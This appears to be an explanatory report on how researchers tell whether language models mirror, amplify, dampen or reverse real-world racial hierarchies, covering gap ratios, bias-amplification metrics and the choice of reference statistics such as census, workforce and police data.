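# Do Language Models Amplify or Reverse Real-World Racial Hierarchies, and How Can One Tell?

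## What does it mean to mirror, amplify or reverse a racial hierarchy?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. People use them to write stories, explain events, screen job applications and answer questions about other people. In doing so, the models assign credit, blame, occupations and marks to members of different racial and ethnic groups. Researchers who study bias in these systems want to know whether the outputs repeat, enlarge, shrink or reverse existing inequalities.

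*Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) builds a test from short sentences with a slot for a person's name and racial group. In one sentence, the person "failed to pass her final math exam", and the model chooses among four causes: low effort, low ability, a difficult task or bad luck. The first two are internal attributions, because they place the cause in the person, and the last two are external. The researchers can put a Black student in the slot, then a White student, and compare the probabilities the model gives to each cause. This is a name-swap test, an experiment that changes only the name or another racial cue in a text and measures how the answer changes.

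Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model assigned the two internal causes 70 percent of the probability for the Black student and 50 percent for the White student. The sentence gives no information about how either student studied, so the 20-point difference would have to come from the name and the label. That would be a finding about the model, but determining whether the model mirrors, amplifies or reverses a hierarchy in society would require a second set of figures for comparison.

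### Where a group pattern can enter a model

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, the model processes a very large body of text, split into words and pieces of words, and at each point computes a probability for every possible next piece. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to make the piece that actually follows slightly more probable. The model can learn racial associations this way without anyone writing a rule about race. If authors tend to put certain surnames near "surgeon" and others near "suspect", taking the surname into account makes predictions slightly more accurate, so the training procedure keeps the adjustments that link those surnames to those words.

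Developers then post-train the model by giving it examples of good answers, having people or other models rate its replies, and adjusting it towards the replies that score well. This stage shapes how the model answers and what it declines to say, and it could weaken a racial pattern. It could also leave the pattern untouched in places the raters never looked. For example, a model that has learned to refuse a crude question about which race is lazier may have had no practice with prompts about failed exams. Or it could overshoot, if raters consistently preferred replies that were generous to a group the raw text treated badly. The training method alone does not determine which of these happens, so researchers have to measure the outputs.

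### One hierarchy or several?

A racial hierarchy is a documented, lasting ordering of racial or ethnic groups on a stated outcome, such as wealth, occupational rank or political office. The outcome must be stated because the ordering can change from one outcome to another, as current figures for the United States show.

For wealth, *The Median Wealth of Black U.S. Households Has Fallen by a Quarter* (DeSilver, 2026) reports median household net worth (what households own minus what they owe) from a Federal Reserve survey. For jobs, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that tracks American employment, publishes yearly averages by race. The matching Hispanic numbers come from its *Employed Hispanic or Latino workers by sex, occupation, class of worker*, and the October 2026 shares come from one of its monthly tables.

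| Group | Median household wealth, 2025 (DeSilver) | Share of workers in management occupations, 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | Share in professional occupations, October 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | Share in transport and material moving, October 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | $332,100 | 13.6% | 25.1% | 6.6% |
| Asian | $677,600 | 12.6% | 41.2% | 5.1% |
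| Hispanic | $79,600 | 8.6% | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| Black | $36,800 | 8.8% | 21.3% | 13.4% |

White Americans rank well above Black and Hispanic Americans in wealth, management and professional work. The median White household, for example, has about nine times the wealth of the median Black household. The rest of the order depends on the measure. Asian households have twice the wealth of White households, and Asian workers are far more likely to hold professional jobs, but White workers have a slight lead in management. Black households have the least wealth, while Hispanic workers are the least likely to hold professional jobs. A model that describes a typical White family as richer than a typical Asian family would fit a loose idea of White people at the top, but it would reverse the actual order of wealth between the two groups.

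The size of a gap also changes over time. By DeSilver's figures, median White wealth was almost 18 times median Black wealth in 1989, a little over 6 times in 2022, and 9 times in 2025. A model whose descriptions of typical households imply a ratio of 8 to 1 would therefore exaggerate the gap in the 2022 survey and understate the gap in the 2025 survey. The order of the lower-ranked groups can change too. The median Black household had more wealth than the median Hispanic household in 1998, the two were level in 2007, and the Hispanic median is now more than double the Black median. Income and wealth do not always move together, either. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that Asian families' median income fell over those three years while their median wealth rose.

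### Status and belonging

All of these hierarchies rank groups by status, as measured by money and jobs. In *Two Axes of Subordination*, Zou and Cheryan (2017) argue that status is only one of two dimensions on which Americans place racial groups. Social psychologists had mostly used a single hierarchy, with White people at the top and African Americans at the bottom, and had never agreed on where to place other groups. Some studies grouped Asian Americans with Black and Latino Americans as disadvantaged minorities, while others placed them separately in the middle.

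The alternative has two axes. One is perceived inferiority or superiority, meaning how much intellectual, economic and occupational prestige people grant a group. The other is perceived cultural foreignness, meaning how far a group seems from people's picture of an American. People see White Americans as high in status and culturally American, and Latinos as low in status and culturally foreign. They see African Americans as low in status but relatively American. They see Asian Americans as higher in status than Black and Latino Americans, but persistently assume that they come from somewhere else.

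Some of the evidence is thin. Zou and Cheryan first used a 1990 national survey in which 1,372 people rated groups on seven-point scales. The average wealth ratings were 4.50 for White people, 3.74 for Asian Americans, 2.89 for Black people and 2.87 for Hispanic Americans. Patriotism stood in for belonging, though it is a rough proxy for whether people regard someone as a foreigner. On that scale, Black people averaged higher than Asian Americans, but only by 4.51 to 4.35.

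Their next study is more persuasive. They asked people online to describe a recent occasion when they had been the target of racial prejudice, and removed explicit mentions of the writer's race. Assistants who did not know the hypothesis then coded 380 of the answers. Among Asian Americans, 40.2 percent described prejudice based on foreignness and 23.9 percent described prejudice based on inferiority. Among African Americans, the figures were 0.9 and 49.6 percent. Roughly a third of Latinos reported each kind. Immigration alone does not explain the result, since 31.5 percent of the Asian Americans born in the United States also described being treated as foreign. However, Asian Americans did not differ reliably from Latinos in how often they reported inferiority-based prejudice, which fits the model less neatly. Zou and Cheryan found that many of those accounts concerned physical weakness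 or a lack of athleticism.

Both axes concern perception, which can differ from economic data. Respondents in 1990 rated White people as wealthier than Asian Americans, but in 2025 the median Asian household had twice the wealth of the median White household. These sources can't show how wrong the respondents were at the time, because the wealth survey's figures for Asian households go back only to 2022. Even so, a model that reproduced the 1990 ratings today would mirror public opinion from that year while reversing the current order of median household wealth.

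### Both axes in ordinary text

If a model learns from text, it matters whether the text contains these axes. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *America's racial framework of superiority and Americanness embedded in natural language*, tested this with word embeddings, an older and simpler technology than today's chatbots. An embedding turns each word into a list of numbers, here 300 of them, based on the words that appear near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The researchers trained their embeddings on a billion words of American English from 1990 to 2019, including newspapers, fiction, blogs, academic articles and film subtitles.

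The researchers represented each racial group with 50 common surnames from the 2010 census, using only names for which at least 70 percent of bearers belonged to that group. They also compiled lists of words for superiority ("intelligent", "honest"), inferiority, Americanness and foreignness ("immigrant", "outsider"). A surname's status score is its average closeness to the superiority words minus its average closeness to the inferiority words. Its Americanness score is calculated the same way from the other two lists. To compare two groups, the researchers divided the difference between their average scores by the spread of scores within the groups.

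White names ranked highest on status, followed by Asian names, with Black and Hispanic names roughly level at the bottom. On Americanness, the order was White, Black, Asian, Hispanic. As the two-axis account predicts, Asian names ranked above Black names on status (by 0.48) but below them on Americanness (by 0.45). The 0.70 gap between Asian and Hispanic names on Americanness was new, since Zou and Cheryan's raters had seen no reliable difference there. The pattern was also widespread, as 85 of 96 comparisons within single types of text did not differ significantly from the rest of the corpus.

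Some details of the ranking call for caution. When Lee and colleagues switched to a measure less sensitive to how often a name occurs, White names no longer ranked above Asian names on status, and Black names moved ahead of Hispanic ones. No group's names were closer to the inferiority words than to the superiority words, so the groups differed only in how strongly their names leaned towards superiority. The choice of surnames may also have affected the results. After the team dropped names that Black and White Americans share, the Black list leaned towards names such as Pierre, Toussaint, Diallo and Mensah, which are common among Haitian and West African families and may have made the whole group appear more foreign. Several of the larger gaps appeared in newspapers and academic articles, perhaps because such writing discusses inequality. An embedding reflects only whether a name and a word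 occur in similar contexts, so it doesn't distinguish a sentence that endorses a stereotype from one that reports it. The first stage of language-model training also starts from such patterns, though a modern model uses far more of the surrounding sentence.

### Five relations between output and reference

The reference is the set of figures that a researcher compares with a model's output. It may be equal shares, a census, workforce data, human judgements or the training text. Reference figures that record how often an attribute or outcome occurs in a real-world group are called base rates. In the 2025 workforce data, 13.6 percent of White workers and 8.8 percent of Black workers were in management occupations, a gap of 4.8 percentage points. Suppose a model writes a thousand short biographies of White workers and a thousand of Black workers, and a researcher counts the managers in each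 set. The counts that follow are invented.

If the model's stories have 136 White managers and 88 Black ones, the model *mirrors* the reference, because the gap has the same direction and about the same size. With 200 and 60, it *amplifies* the gap, which has the same direction but is larger. With 120 and 105, it *dampens* the gap, which has the same direction but is smaller. With 90 and 130, it *reverses* the hierarchy, because the group that ranks lower in the workforce ranks higher in the stories.

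These labels describe the gap between groups, not the overall level. A model that produced 300 White and 252 Black managers would have far too many managers in its stories, but it would still mirror the real gap of 4.8 points if the gap is measured by subtraction. Measured by division, the gap would be smaller than the real one. The labels also don't measure harm. In everyday speech, "amplification" often means making society more unequal, and a model that only mirrors the gap could do that if an employer used its output to decide whom to interview.

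*Erasure* means that a group almost disappears from the output, whatever its share in the reference. Hispanic workers held 13.5 percent of American management jobs in 2025, so if a model generated a thousand managers with no race specified, about 135 would have to be Hispanic to match the workforce. If only five were, the model would have erased Hispanic managers. A researcher who compared only Black and White characters would miss this.

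### Causes, roles and decisions

These labels are easiest to apply when the model is assigning roles or jobs, because governments count who holds which job. Even then, the label can depend on the reference chosen. If a model made managers of 110 out of every thousand people in each racial group, it would be dampening the gap in the actual workforce but mirroring a reference of equal shares.

When a model gives scores or makes decisions, such as marking an essay, ranking a résumé or approving a loan, researchers can give it the same file under two names. The natural comparison is with identical treatment, or with how human assessors treated the same files. Each group's wealth has no direct bearing on whether two identical résumés deserve the same score.

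Causes are the hardest to compare with the real world, because no agency records what proportion of Black and White students fail mathematics for lack of effort. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their test has no correct answers, since each sentence gives little more than an identity and an outcome. They judge direction against a broader sense of which groups hold power. For example, when models attribute White people's failures more strongly to the people themselves in paired comparisons, Raj and colleagues interpret the result as running counter to real-world power relations. This is a reasonable use of "reversal", but it is looser than for the count of managers, because there is no measured real-world gap to compare with the models' answers.

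Researchers could measure a human gap for the two exam students by asking teachers the same question. Suppose the teachers chose an internal cause for 60 percent of Black students and 50 percent of White students, a gap of 10 points. The model's 70 and 50 percent, a gap of 20 points, would then be amplification. If the teachers' figures were 80 and 50 percent, a gap of 30 points, the same model answers would be dampening.

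## How is amplification told apart from reversal in numbers?

The gap ratio is the gap in the model's output divided by the gap in the reference. A ratio above 1 means amplification, about 1 means mirroring, between 0 and 1 means dampening, and below 0 means reversal.

In the invented manager stories, the reference gap was 4.8 points. Dividing each model's gap by the reference gap gives a ratio of 2.9 for the amplifying model (14 points), 0.31 for the dampening model (1.5 points), and −0.83 for the reversing model (−4 points).

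A model can greatly over-represent the lower-ranked group without reversing the hierarchy. Suppose the White figure stays at 136 per thousand while the Black figure rises from 88 to 135. The model then produces over 50 percent more Black managers than the workforce data would give, but White characters are still slightly ahead. The ratio of the model's gap to the real gap is 0.02, which counts as dampening. The order reverses only when the Black figure reaches 137.

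The ratio is unreliable when the reference gap is close to zero. For example, Black workers lead Hispanic workers in management by only 0.2 points. A model that put Black characters 3 points ahead would score 15, and one that put Hispanic characters 3 points ahead would score −15. Neither score means much, because the real groups are nearly equal and a small survey error could swap their order. In such cases it is better to report the model's gap by itself.

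A published version of the ratio has the same weakness. Much of the work on these measures concerns gender in images, but the same arithmetic can be applied to race. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, asked image generators for pictures of people at work and measured how far the share of men was from 50 percent. The score divides that distance by the same distance in labour data, subtracts 1 and multiplies by 100. A score of 0 means the images mirror the labour data, and anything below −100 means reversal. Compared with American data, Runway's Gen-4 scored +43.8 and Amazon's Nova Canvas −58.5.

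Those scores cover only jobs with a strong gender stereotype. In a third set of jobs, men were 49.76 percent of American workers, 52.75 percent of workers worldwide and 68.3 percent of the people in the images. The gap ratio for these jobs would be about −76 with the American figure, a huge reversal, and about 7 with the global one, an amplification. It is also easy to misread whether a group is over- or under-represented. Men held 17.0 percent of the stereotypically female jobs and appeared in 22.5 percent of the images, a slight over-representation that Contreras describes as an under-representation. The ratio of 0.83 indicates mild dampening.

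A measured gap can also be partly due to chance. With a thousand stories per group, the 1.5-point gap in the dampening example has a 95 percent margin of error of about 2.8 points, so the ratio could lie anywhere from −0.26 to 0.89. The gap in the stories is probably smaller than the real-world gap, but which group ranks higher is uncertain. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) checked 48 fairness papers from leading machine-learning conferences and found that 25 reported a fairness measure without error bars.

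### One output, several references

Suppose group B makes up 12 percent of a population, 8 percent of its managers, 35 percent of the managers in a model's training text, and 30 percent of the managers the model generates. Everyone else belongs to group A. Deciding from these shares whether the model amplifies or reverses a hierarchy requires a reference for comparison and a neutral point, the share at which neither group is ahead.

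If the question is which group's members are more likely to be managers, the neutral point is 12 percent, the share of posts group B would hold if both groups reached management at the same rate. Suppose there are 1,000 people, 120 of them in group B, and 100 management posts. In reality group B holds 8 of the posts, so 6.7 percent of group B and 10.5 percent of group A are managers. In the model's output group B holds 30, and the figures are 25 and 8 percent. Group A's lead of 3.8 percentage points becomes a deficit of 17, so the ratio of the model's gap to the real one is −4.5. If the question is which group readers will meet more often as managers, the neutral point is 50 percent. Group B is 42 points short of that in reality and 20 points short in the output, a ratio of 0.48.

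| Reference | Group B's share in it | Verdict on the model's 30%, neutral point 12% | Verdict on the model's 30%, neutral point 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real managers | 8% | Reversal (−4.5) | Dampening (0.48) |
| Population | 12% | No ratio: B is 18 points over | Dampening (0.53) |
| Training text | 35% | Dampening (0.78) | Amplification (1.33) |
| Equal halves | 50% | Dampening (0.47) | No ratio: B is 20 points short |

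One researcher could report that this model reverses the racial hierarchy in management, and another that it amplifies the bias in its training text, and both would have calculated correctly.

The choice of reference also changes the result for real models. Wang and Russakovsky tested a model that fills in blanks in sentences, using 32 occupations and the pronouns "he" and "she". They scored the same outputs against several references, with positive scores meaning amplification. The score was +0.137 against an equal split, +0.037 against Wikipedia word counts and −0.125 against American labour statistics. The negative average doesn't show that the model leaned towards "he" overall, which strengthened the stereotype for some occupations and weakened it for others.

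Measured amplification also depends on which training examples are used for comparison. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion with its training images. Using every training caption that named an occupation, it found an average amplification of 12.57 points. But captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, as in "female mechanic", and the test prompts never mentioned it. Amplification fell to 4.35 points when the comparison used only captions that resembled the prompts and left gender out.

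### The choice of scale

So far, every gap has been the difference between two percentages. Suppose 2 percent of group A and 1 percent of group B hold some job in reality, and a model gives the job to 20 percent of group A and 12 percent of group B. The difference grows from 1 percentage point to 8, which is amplification, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.67, which is dampening. A third measure uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The log-odds gap, which is the difference between the logarithms of the two groups' odds, falls from 0.70 to 0.61, which is also dampening.

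Health statisticians know that absolute and relative gaps can move in opposite directions. *Measuring health disparities* (Moonesinghe and Beckles, 2015) gives the example of infant deaths in the United States. Between 1950 and 1988, the gap between Black and White infants fell from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births, while the relative gap, which is the difference divided by the White rate, rose from 0.64 to 1.07. The paper also shows that when both groups' rates rise, the relative gap grows only if the absolute gap grows by a larger proportion than the lower rate does. In the job example, the lower rate grew twelvefold and the absolute gap eightfold, so the relative gap shrank.

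Division can also give different answers depending on whether one counts successes or failures. *Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014) describes a hypothetical test that 20 percent of one group and 37 percent of another fail. Lowering the pass mark cuts the failure rates to 5 and 13 percent. The ratio of failure rates rises from 1.85 to 2.60, while the ratio of pass rates falls from 1.27 to 1.09. Real poverty figures show a similar pattern. In 2004, Black Americans were 2.08 times as likely as White Americans to have incomes below 125 percent of the poverty line, and 2.48 times as likely to have incomes below 75 percent of it. The gap in percentage points, however, was smaller at the lower line.

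This matters for language models that describe nearly everyone as successful. The ratio between groups' success rates will tend to be close to 1 and the ratio between their failure rates large, even if the model hardly distinguishes between the groups. Log-odds avoid this problem because counting failures instead of successes changes only the sign of the gap.

Reversal doesn't depend on the scale. If group A has a higher rate than group B, the difference (A minus B) is positive, the ratio (A divided by B) is above 1 and the log-odds gap is positive. However, changing the scale can turn amplification into dampening. A study that reports all four rates lets readers check the size of the gap on whichever scale they prefer.

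### The 2017 measure of bias amplification

The best-known measure subtracts a group's share in the training data from its share in the system's output. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied systems that label the activity in a photograph and whether the person in it is a man or a woman. For each activity, they calculated a bias score, the share of its images that show a given group. Women were 66 percent of the people cooking in the training photographs and 84 percent in the system's labels, an amplification of 0.18.

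The overall score uses only the pairs of activity and group in which the group had more than an equal share of the training images (more than half when there are two groups). The training share is subtracted from the predicted share for each pair, and the differences are added up and divided by the number of activities. The score was 0.050 for activities and 0.036 in a second test, which used objects.

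The score isn't divided by the reference gap, so a small gap doesn't inflate it. But a negative score can mean either dampening or reversal, and telling which requires the underlying shares. If the predicted share of women among people cooking had been 55 percent, the score would have been −0.11, which is dampening. At 40 percent, it would have been −0.26, which is reversal.

Wang and Russakovsky found three other flaws. One is that the measure ignores groups with less than an equal share. In their example with three groups, 40 of 50 people in the first group, 10 of 50 in the second and 20 of 30 in the third are painting. A model labels the first group correctly, but labels nobody in the second and everybody in the third as painting. The differences between the groups have grown, but the score is 0, because only the first group has more than a third of the actual painters and its share hasn't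 changed.

Another flaw is that the 2017 measure uses an equal share as the neutral point even when the groups differ in size. In one photograph collection, men were about 71 percent of everyone pictured but 56 percent of the people pictured with ovens, so ovens were associated with women. The measure treated ovens as a male object because men's share was above half. The trained system strengthened the association with women by cutting men's share to 46 percent, but the measure recorded this as a reduction in bias. With four racial groups, the equal share would be a quarter, and most American occupations would count as White-associated, including many in which the White share of workers is lower than the White share of the population.

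The measure also mixes up two kinds of error. Men's share of the people with keyboards rose from 70 percent in the training data to 83 percent in the predictions. The system may have detected keyboards near men where there were none, or it may have mislabelled women near keyboards as men. Wang and Russakovsky traced the increase to the second error. The system labelled too many people as men overall, and when they corrected that proportion, the average amplification across objects fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

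### The directional version

Their replacement keeps the two kinds of error apart. In its group-to-outcome form, it starts with the difference for each group and outcome:

Δ = (rate of the outcome in the group, according to the model) − (rate of the outcome in the group, in the reference)

A second quantity, y, records the direction of the association in the reference. It is 1 if the group and the outcome occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated, and 0 otherwise. The score is the average, over all pairs of group and outcome, of

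y × Δ + (1 − y) × (−Δ)

A rise therefore counts as amplification for a group that already has the outcome unusually often, as does a fall for a group that has it unusually rarely. In the painting example, the three groups contribute 0, 0.20 and 0.33, for an average of 0.18. The outcome-to-group form swaps the roles and measures how often the model assigns each group, given the outcome. For a language model, the first form suits a name-swap test, in which the researcher supplies the race and the model supplies the job. The second suits a prompt in which the researcher specifies a manager and the model supplies the race.

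For the invented managers, the group-to-outcome score is +4.6 points for the amplifying model, −1.65 for the dampening one and −4.4 for the reversing one. With two groups and one outcome, the score always equals half the change in the gap, so the order of the groups flips once the score drops below minus half the reference gap, here −2.4 points. A reader therefore needs both the score and the reference gap to tell whether the order has flipped.

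*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) interprets a negative score as meaning that the model dampens the bias, while *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2023) interprets it as meaning that the bias in the predictions runs in the opposite direction. Either can be true, depending on how far below zero the score is. Hall and colleagues also point out that a score of 0 means only that the model is as biased as its data. Amplification is impossible where the data are already completely one-sided, because the gap cannot grow.

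Averaging scores can also hide changes in opposite directions. *Men Also Do Laundry* describes a model with scores of +0.61 on one attribute and −0.60 on another, which together suggest almost no amplification. The paper instead averages the sizes of the changes and ignores their signs. The changes then no longer cancel out, but amplification, dampening and reversal all produce positive scores. Seshadri and colleagues measured how much farther the output was from 50 percent than the training data was, so a move from 30 percent women to 70 percent would score 0, the same as no change. They excluded occupations that crossed 50 percent.

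The word "amplification" can mislead. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) examined a model trained on hospital notes and counted a result as bias amplification when the model's gap had the opposite sign to the gap in the notes, which this report calls reversal. For example, "refused" appeared 15.38 times per 10,000 words in notes on Black patients and 7.75 times in notes on White patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a White man. Of 32 statistically significant results, 21 had opposite signs. This test identifies reversals, but it does not distinguish between amplification, mirroring and dampening, since all three keep the original sign.

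### Shift and slope

When a study covers many occupations, a regression can show separately whether a model over- or under-represents a group in general and whether it exaggerates the differences between occupations. An average would combine the two. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to compare the people that models invent with American workforce data. The regression fits a line through a graph in which each point is an occupation, with the group's real share on the horizontal axis and its share in the model's output on the vertical axis. The line's height at a typical occupation shows the general over- or under-representation, and its slope shows whether the differences are exaggerated.

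Suppose group B's real shares in three jobs are 10, 20 and 30 percent. If a model produces 20, 30 and 40 percent, it has raised the group's share by 10 points in every job, and the slope of the model's shares against the real ones is 1. If it produces 5, 20 and 35 percent, the middle share is unchanged but the slope is 1.5, which is amplification, because the model lowers the group's smallest share and raises its largest. Shares of 15, 20 and 25 percent give a slope of 0.5, which is dampening. Shares of 30, 20 and 10 percent give a slope of −1, which is reversal, because group B appears most often in the job where its real share is smallest.

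A straight line would eventually predict shares below 0 or above 100 percent, so van der Linden and colleagues fit the model's shares on the log-odds scale, which produces a curve that flattens out at both ends. They measure the shift at the group's median real share, where most occupations lie, rather than at a real share of zero, which hardly any occupation has.

A low slope alone doesn't show that a model has overcome occupational stereotypes, because the model may have nearly erased the group. If the model gave group B 1 percent of every job, the slope would be 0, but the shift of −19 points in the middle job would reveal the near-erasure. Van der Linden and colleagues interpret their low slope for Black workers as near-erasure too. The slope also doesn't show which group is larger within a job. If group B's real shares were 42, 45 and 48 percent and the model raised each by 10 points,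 the slope would still be 1, although group B would have gone from minority to majority in all three jobs.

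## Which real-world figures can serve as the reference?

Every measure so far can be calculated with any reference figures, so the calculation doesn't determine which figures to choose. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked each of six recent language models 30 times to invent a chief executive in the United States. Between 77 and 100 percent of the characters were women, depending on the model. Women are 33.0 percent of American chief executives and 49.8 percent of American residents. The models therefore reversed the gender gap if the reference is actual chief executives, but created a large gap in women's favour if the reference is the population, which has almost no gap.

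The choice matters even more for race, because racial groups usually differ greatly in size. In a larger test covering race, religion and sexual orientation, Zheng and colleagues compared the same invented characters with each country's population and then with equal shares for each group. Changing the reference changed the classification of 12.8 to 40.0 percent of cases, depending on how large a mismatch they tolerated.

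### What each reference can show

A researcher can use *equal shares* as the reference to test whether readers will meet every group equally often. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025), which examines the jobs that models recommend by gender and country, treats an even distribution as the unbiased ideal. This reference needs no outside statistics, but it depends on how the researcher draws the categories. Four racial groups would each get 25 percent, but if the researcher split Asian people into two groups, their combined share would rise to 40 percent. Equal shares also give more weight to each member of a smaller group. If one group is five times the size of another, each member of the smaller group counts five times as much.

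A *census* reference tests whether the model's characters resemble the people of a place. Zheng and colleagues defend it for ordinary requests that name a job and a country. They argue that the residents of that country are the people whose inclusion matters, and that each resident should count equally. The expected racial shares are then the same for surgeons and cleaners. They present this as a moral premise that others may reject, since population statistics can't show that fiction ought to match them. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) goes beyond head counts by comparing models with American survey figures on politics, religion and social class within each racial group.

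*Workforce data* show whether a model reproduces who holds a job now, although American figures record Hispanic ethnicity separately from race. Zheng and colleagues would use these data to simulate the workforce or reconstruct a historical setting. They object to using them as a default because schooling, hiring practices and discrimination helped produce today's shares, and counting those shares accurately doesn't make them a standard. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) leaves the choice of reference to the user, and adjusts models to either an even split of men and women in each profession or the real split.

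The pool of *qualified applicants* is a natural reference for hiring because it separates an employer's choices from earlier differences in training. Suppose a group makes up 12 percent of a country's population, 6 percent of its trained engineers and 4 percent of its working engineers. A model that gave the group 6 percent of engineering jobs would match the trained pool, but it would over-represent the group compared with the workforce and under-represent it compared with the census. Deciding who counts as qualified is difficult. If the definition requires a degree from a costly university, the reference will also reflect the barriers to attending that university.

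*Human judgements* show whether a model judges as people do. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that compared nine models with the answers of American demographic groups to 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. It also describes models that could accurately state a group's likely opinions but did not reproduce the spread of those opinions when answering as individual members. Two researchers could therefore reach different verdicts from the same survey if one asked a model to describe a group's opinions and the other asked it to answer as members of that group. A model that agrees with people may also still be unfair, because the people may be biased.

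Comparing a model's output with its *training text* shows what the model added to the patterns it learned. Seshadri and colleagues point out that this differs from how well the text and the model together reflect reality. If the text exaggerates a real gap and the model copies it exactly, the model mirrors its text but amplifies the gap relative to society.

### Matching the training data to the prompt

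Seshadri and colleagues found less amplification in Stable Diffusion when they compared its images with training images whose captions resembled the prompts. For example, when prompts for engineers didn't mention gender, 10 percent of the engineers generated were women. Women were also 10 percent of engineers in the training images whose captions didn't mention gender, so the model had reproduced the share from the captions most like its prompts. Where captions did mention gender, women were 40 percent of engineers, which raised their share across all the training images to 25 percent. Comparing the generated images with that overall figure would suggest strong amplification.

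Captions mentioned gender for 68 percent of female mechanics and 30 percent of male ones. When the researchers removed captions that mentioned gender, average amplification fell from 12.57 to 8.66 points. When they instead chose captions worded similarly to the prompts, it fell to 6.76, and doing both lowered it to 4.35. Wording matters because many captions containing "president" described the head of a company or club, while the model mostly drew heads of state.

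In a final test, the researchers used the training captions themselves as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. This figure slightly understates the problem, because some captions specify gender with words such as "woman". Among captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. Most of the original result therefore came from the way the comparison was made, and a small part remained unexplained.

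The study measured gender in images, but the same problem could affect race in text. If writers mention a scientist's race mainly when they think readers won't expect it, a count of racial labels near the word "scientist" will overstate the share of minority scientists in the text. A model that indicates race only through names might then seem to under-represent minority scientists when compared with that count.

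### Disease rankings in a model, its training text and the population

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, compared models with both their training text and American health data for 89 diseases and six racial and ethnic groups. They counted how often each disease's name appeared near a word for each group in The Pile, a large public collection of English text. They also wrote ten sentence templates, such as one stating that patients with a disease are usually members of a certain group in America, and measured the probability each model gave each version. They then ranked the groups for each disease. Official prevalence figures were readily available for only 15 of the 89 diseases.

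The rankings of racial groups from the text, the health data and the models differed. In the text, White people ranked first for 87 diseases and Indigenous people ranked second from last for 86. In the health data, Indigenous people often ranked first. Models trained only on The Pile usually ranked Black or White people first and Hispanic people second from last. Their rankings matched the text's mainly in placing Pacific Islanders last.

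Chen and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The models' rankings had a tau near 0 with real prevalence and usually a somewhat higher one with the text. None of the other models tested, which included Llama 2 and Llama 3, scored above 0.35 against real prevalence. A tau near 0 doesn't fit any of the labels for a gap. The models neither preserved nor reversed the real order, and a researcher who looked at a single disease could have found almost any relation.

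Part of the mismatch between the text and the population comes from comparing counts in the text with health rates per 10,000 people. Writers may mention White people more often overall, which would put them first in the counts even for diseases that affect them less. The counting method also couldn't distinguish "white" as a race from "white" in "white blood cells". The results describe models from 2024 or earlier, but the comparison is still useful because it shows that one reference may give little information about another.

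### Police records and the people missing from them

A researcher might compare the race of a model's fictional suspects with police statistics, but those statistics depend on whom the police choose to stop. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) gives the example of officers who stop White people only for serious crimes but stop minorities whatever they are doing. The table illustrates this example with invented numbers.

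| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| People the police see | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stops for violent crime | 50 | 50 |
| Stops without a serious reason | 0 | 200 |
| Uses of force | 20 | 30 |
| Force per stop | 40% | 12% |
| Force per person seen | 2% | 3% |

In both groups, officers use force on 20 of the 50 people they stop for violent crime. They also use force on 10 of the 200 Black people they stop without good reason. The police records contain only the stops, and the force rate in them is much higher for White people because the discriminatory stops add many encounters without force to the Black total. The records therefore appear to show bias against White people.

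Knox and colleagues argue that this problem affects real studies. They reanalysed stops in New York from 2003 to 2013. An analysis that ignored bias in the stops would attribute 10 percent of the force used on Black and Hispanic people to discrimination, while their corrected estimate was 39 percent. For handcuffing, the correction raised the estimated number of people affected from about 10,000 to about 56,000. The correction requires an outside estimate of the share of stops that would not have happened to a White person, which they put at roughly a third. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026), in *Corrigendum*, reported that a coding error had set this share at 35 percent for Black people instead of the intended 32 percent. Fixing the error changed the published estimates slightly and did not change the conclusions.

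Selected records can still support narrower conclusions. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) considers prosecutors who read an arrest report and decide whether to bring charges. If researchers have the same reports, they can compare similar cases and estimate discrimination by the prosecutors, even if the police discriminated when making the arrests. This works only if the researchers have everything relevant that the prosecutors saw. If prosecutors also read witness statements that the researchers don't have, and White suspects' cases contained more of them, the comparison could mislead. The method also covers only people the police arrested, so it can't turn arrest counts into a measure of who commits crime.

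Victim surveys provide a partial check on arrest figures because they don't depend on police decisions. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) compared American arrests for non-fatal violence with a national survey that asks victims to describe their attackers.

| Group | Share of residents | Share of offenders victims described | Share of offenders in incidents reported to police | Share of arrests |
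|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60.4% | 52.2% | 48.3% | 45.9% |
| Black | 12.5% | 28.9% | 34.9% | 33.0% |
| Hispanic | 18.3% | 14.2% | 12.6% | 17.6% |

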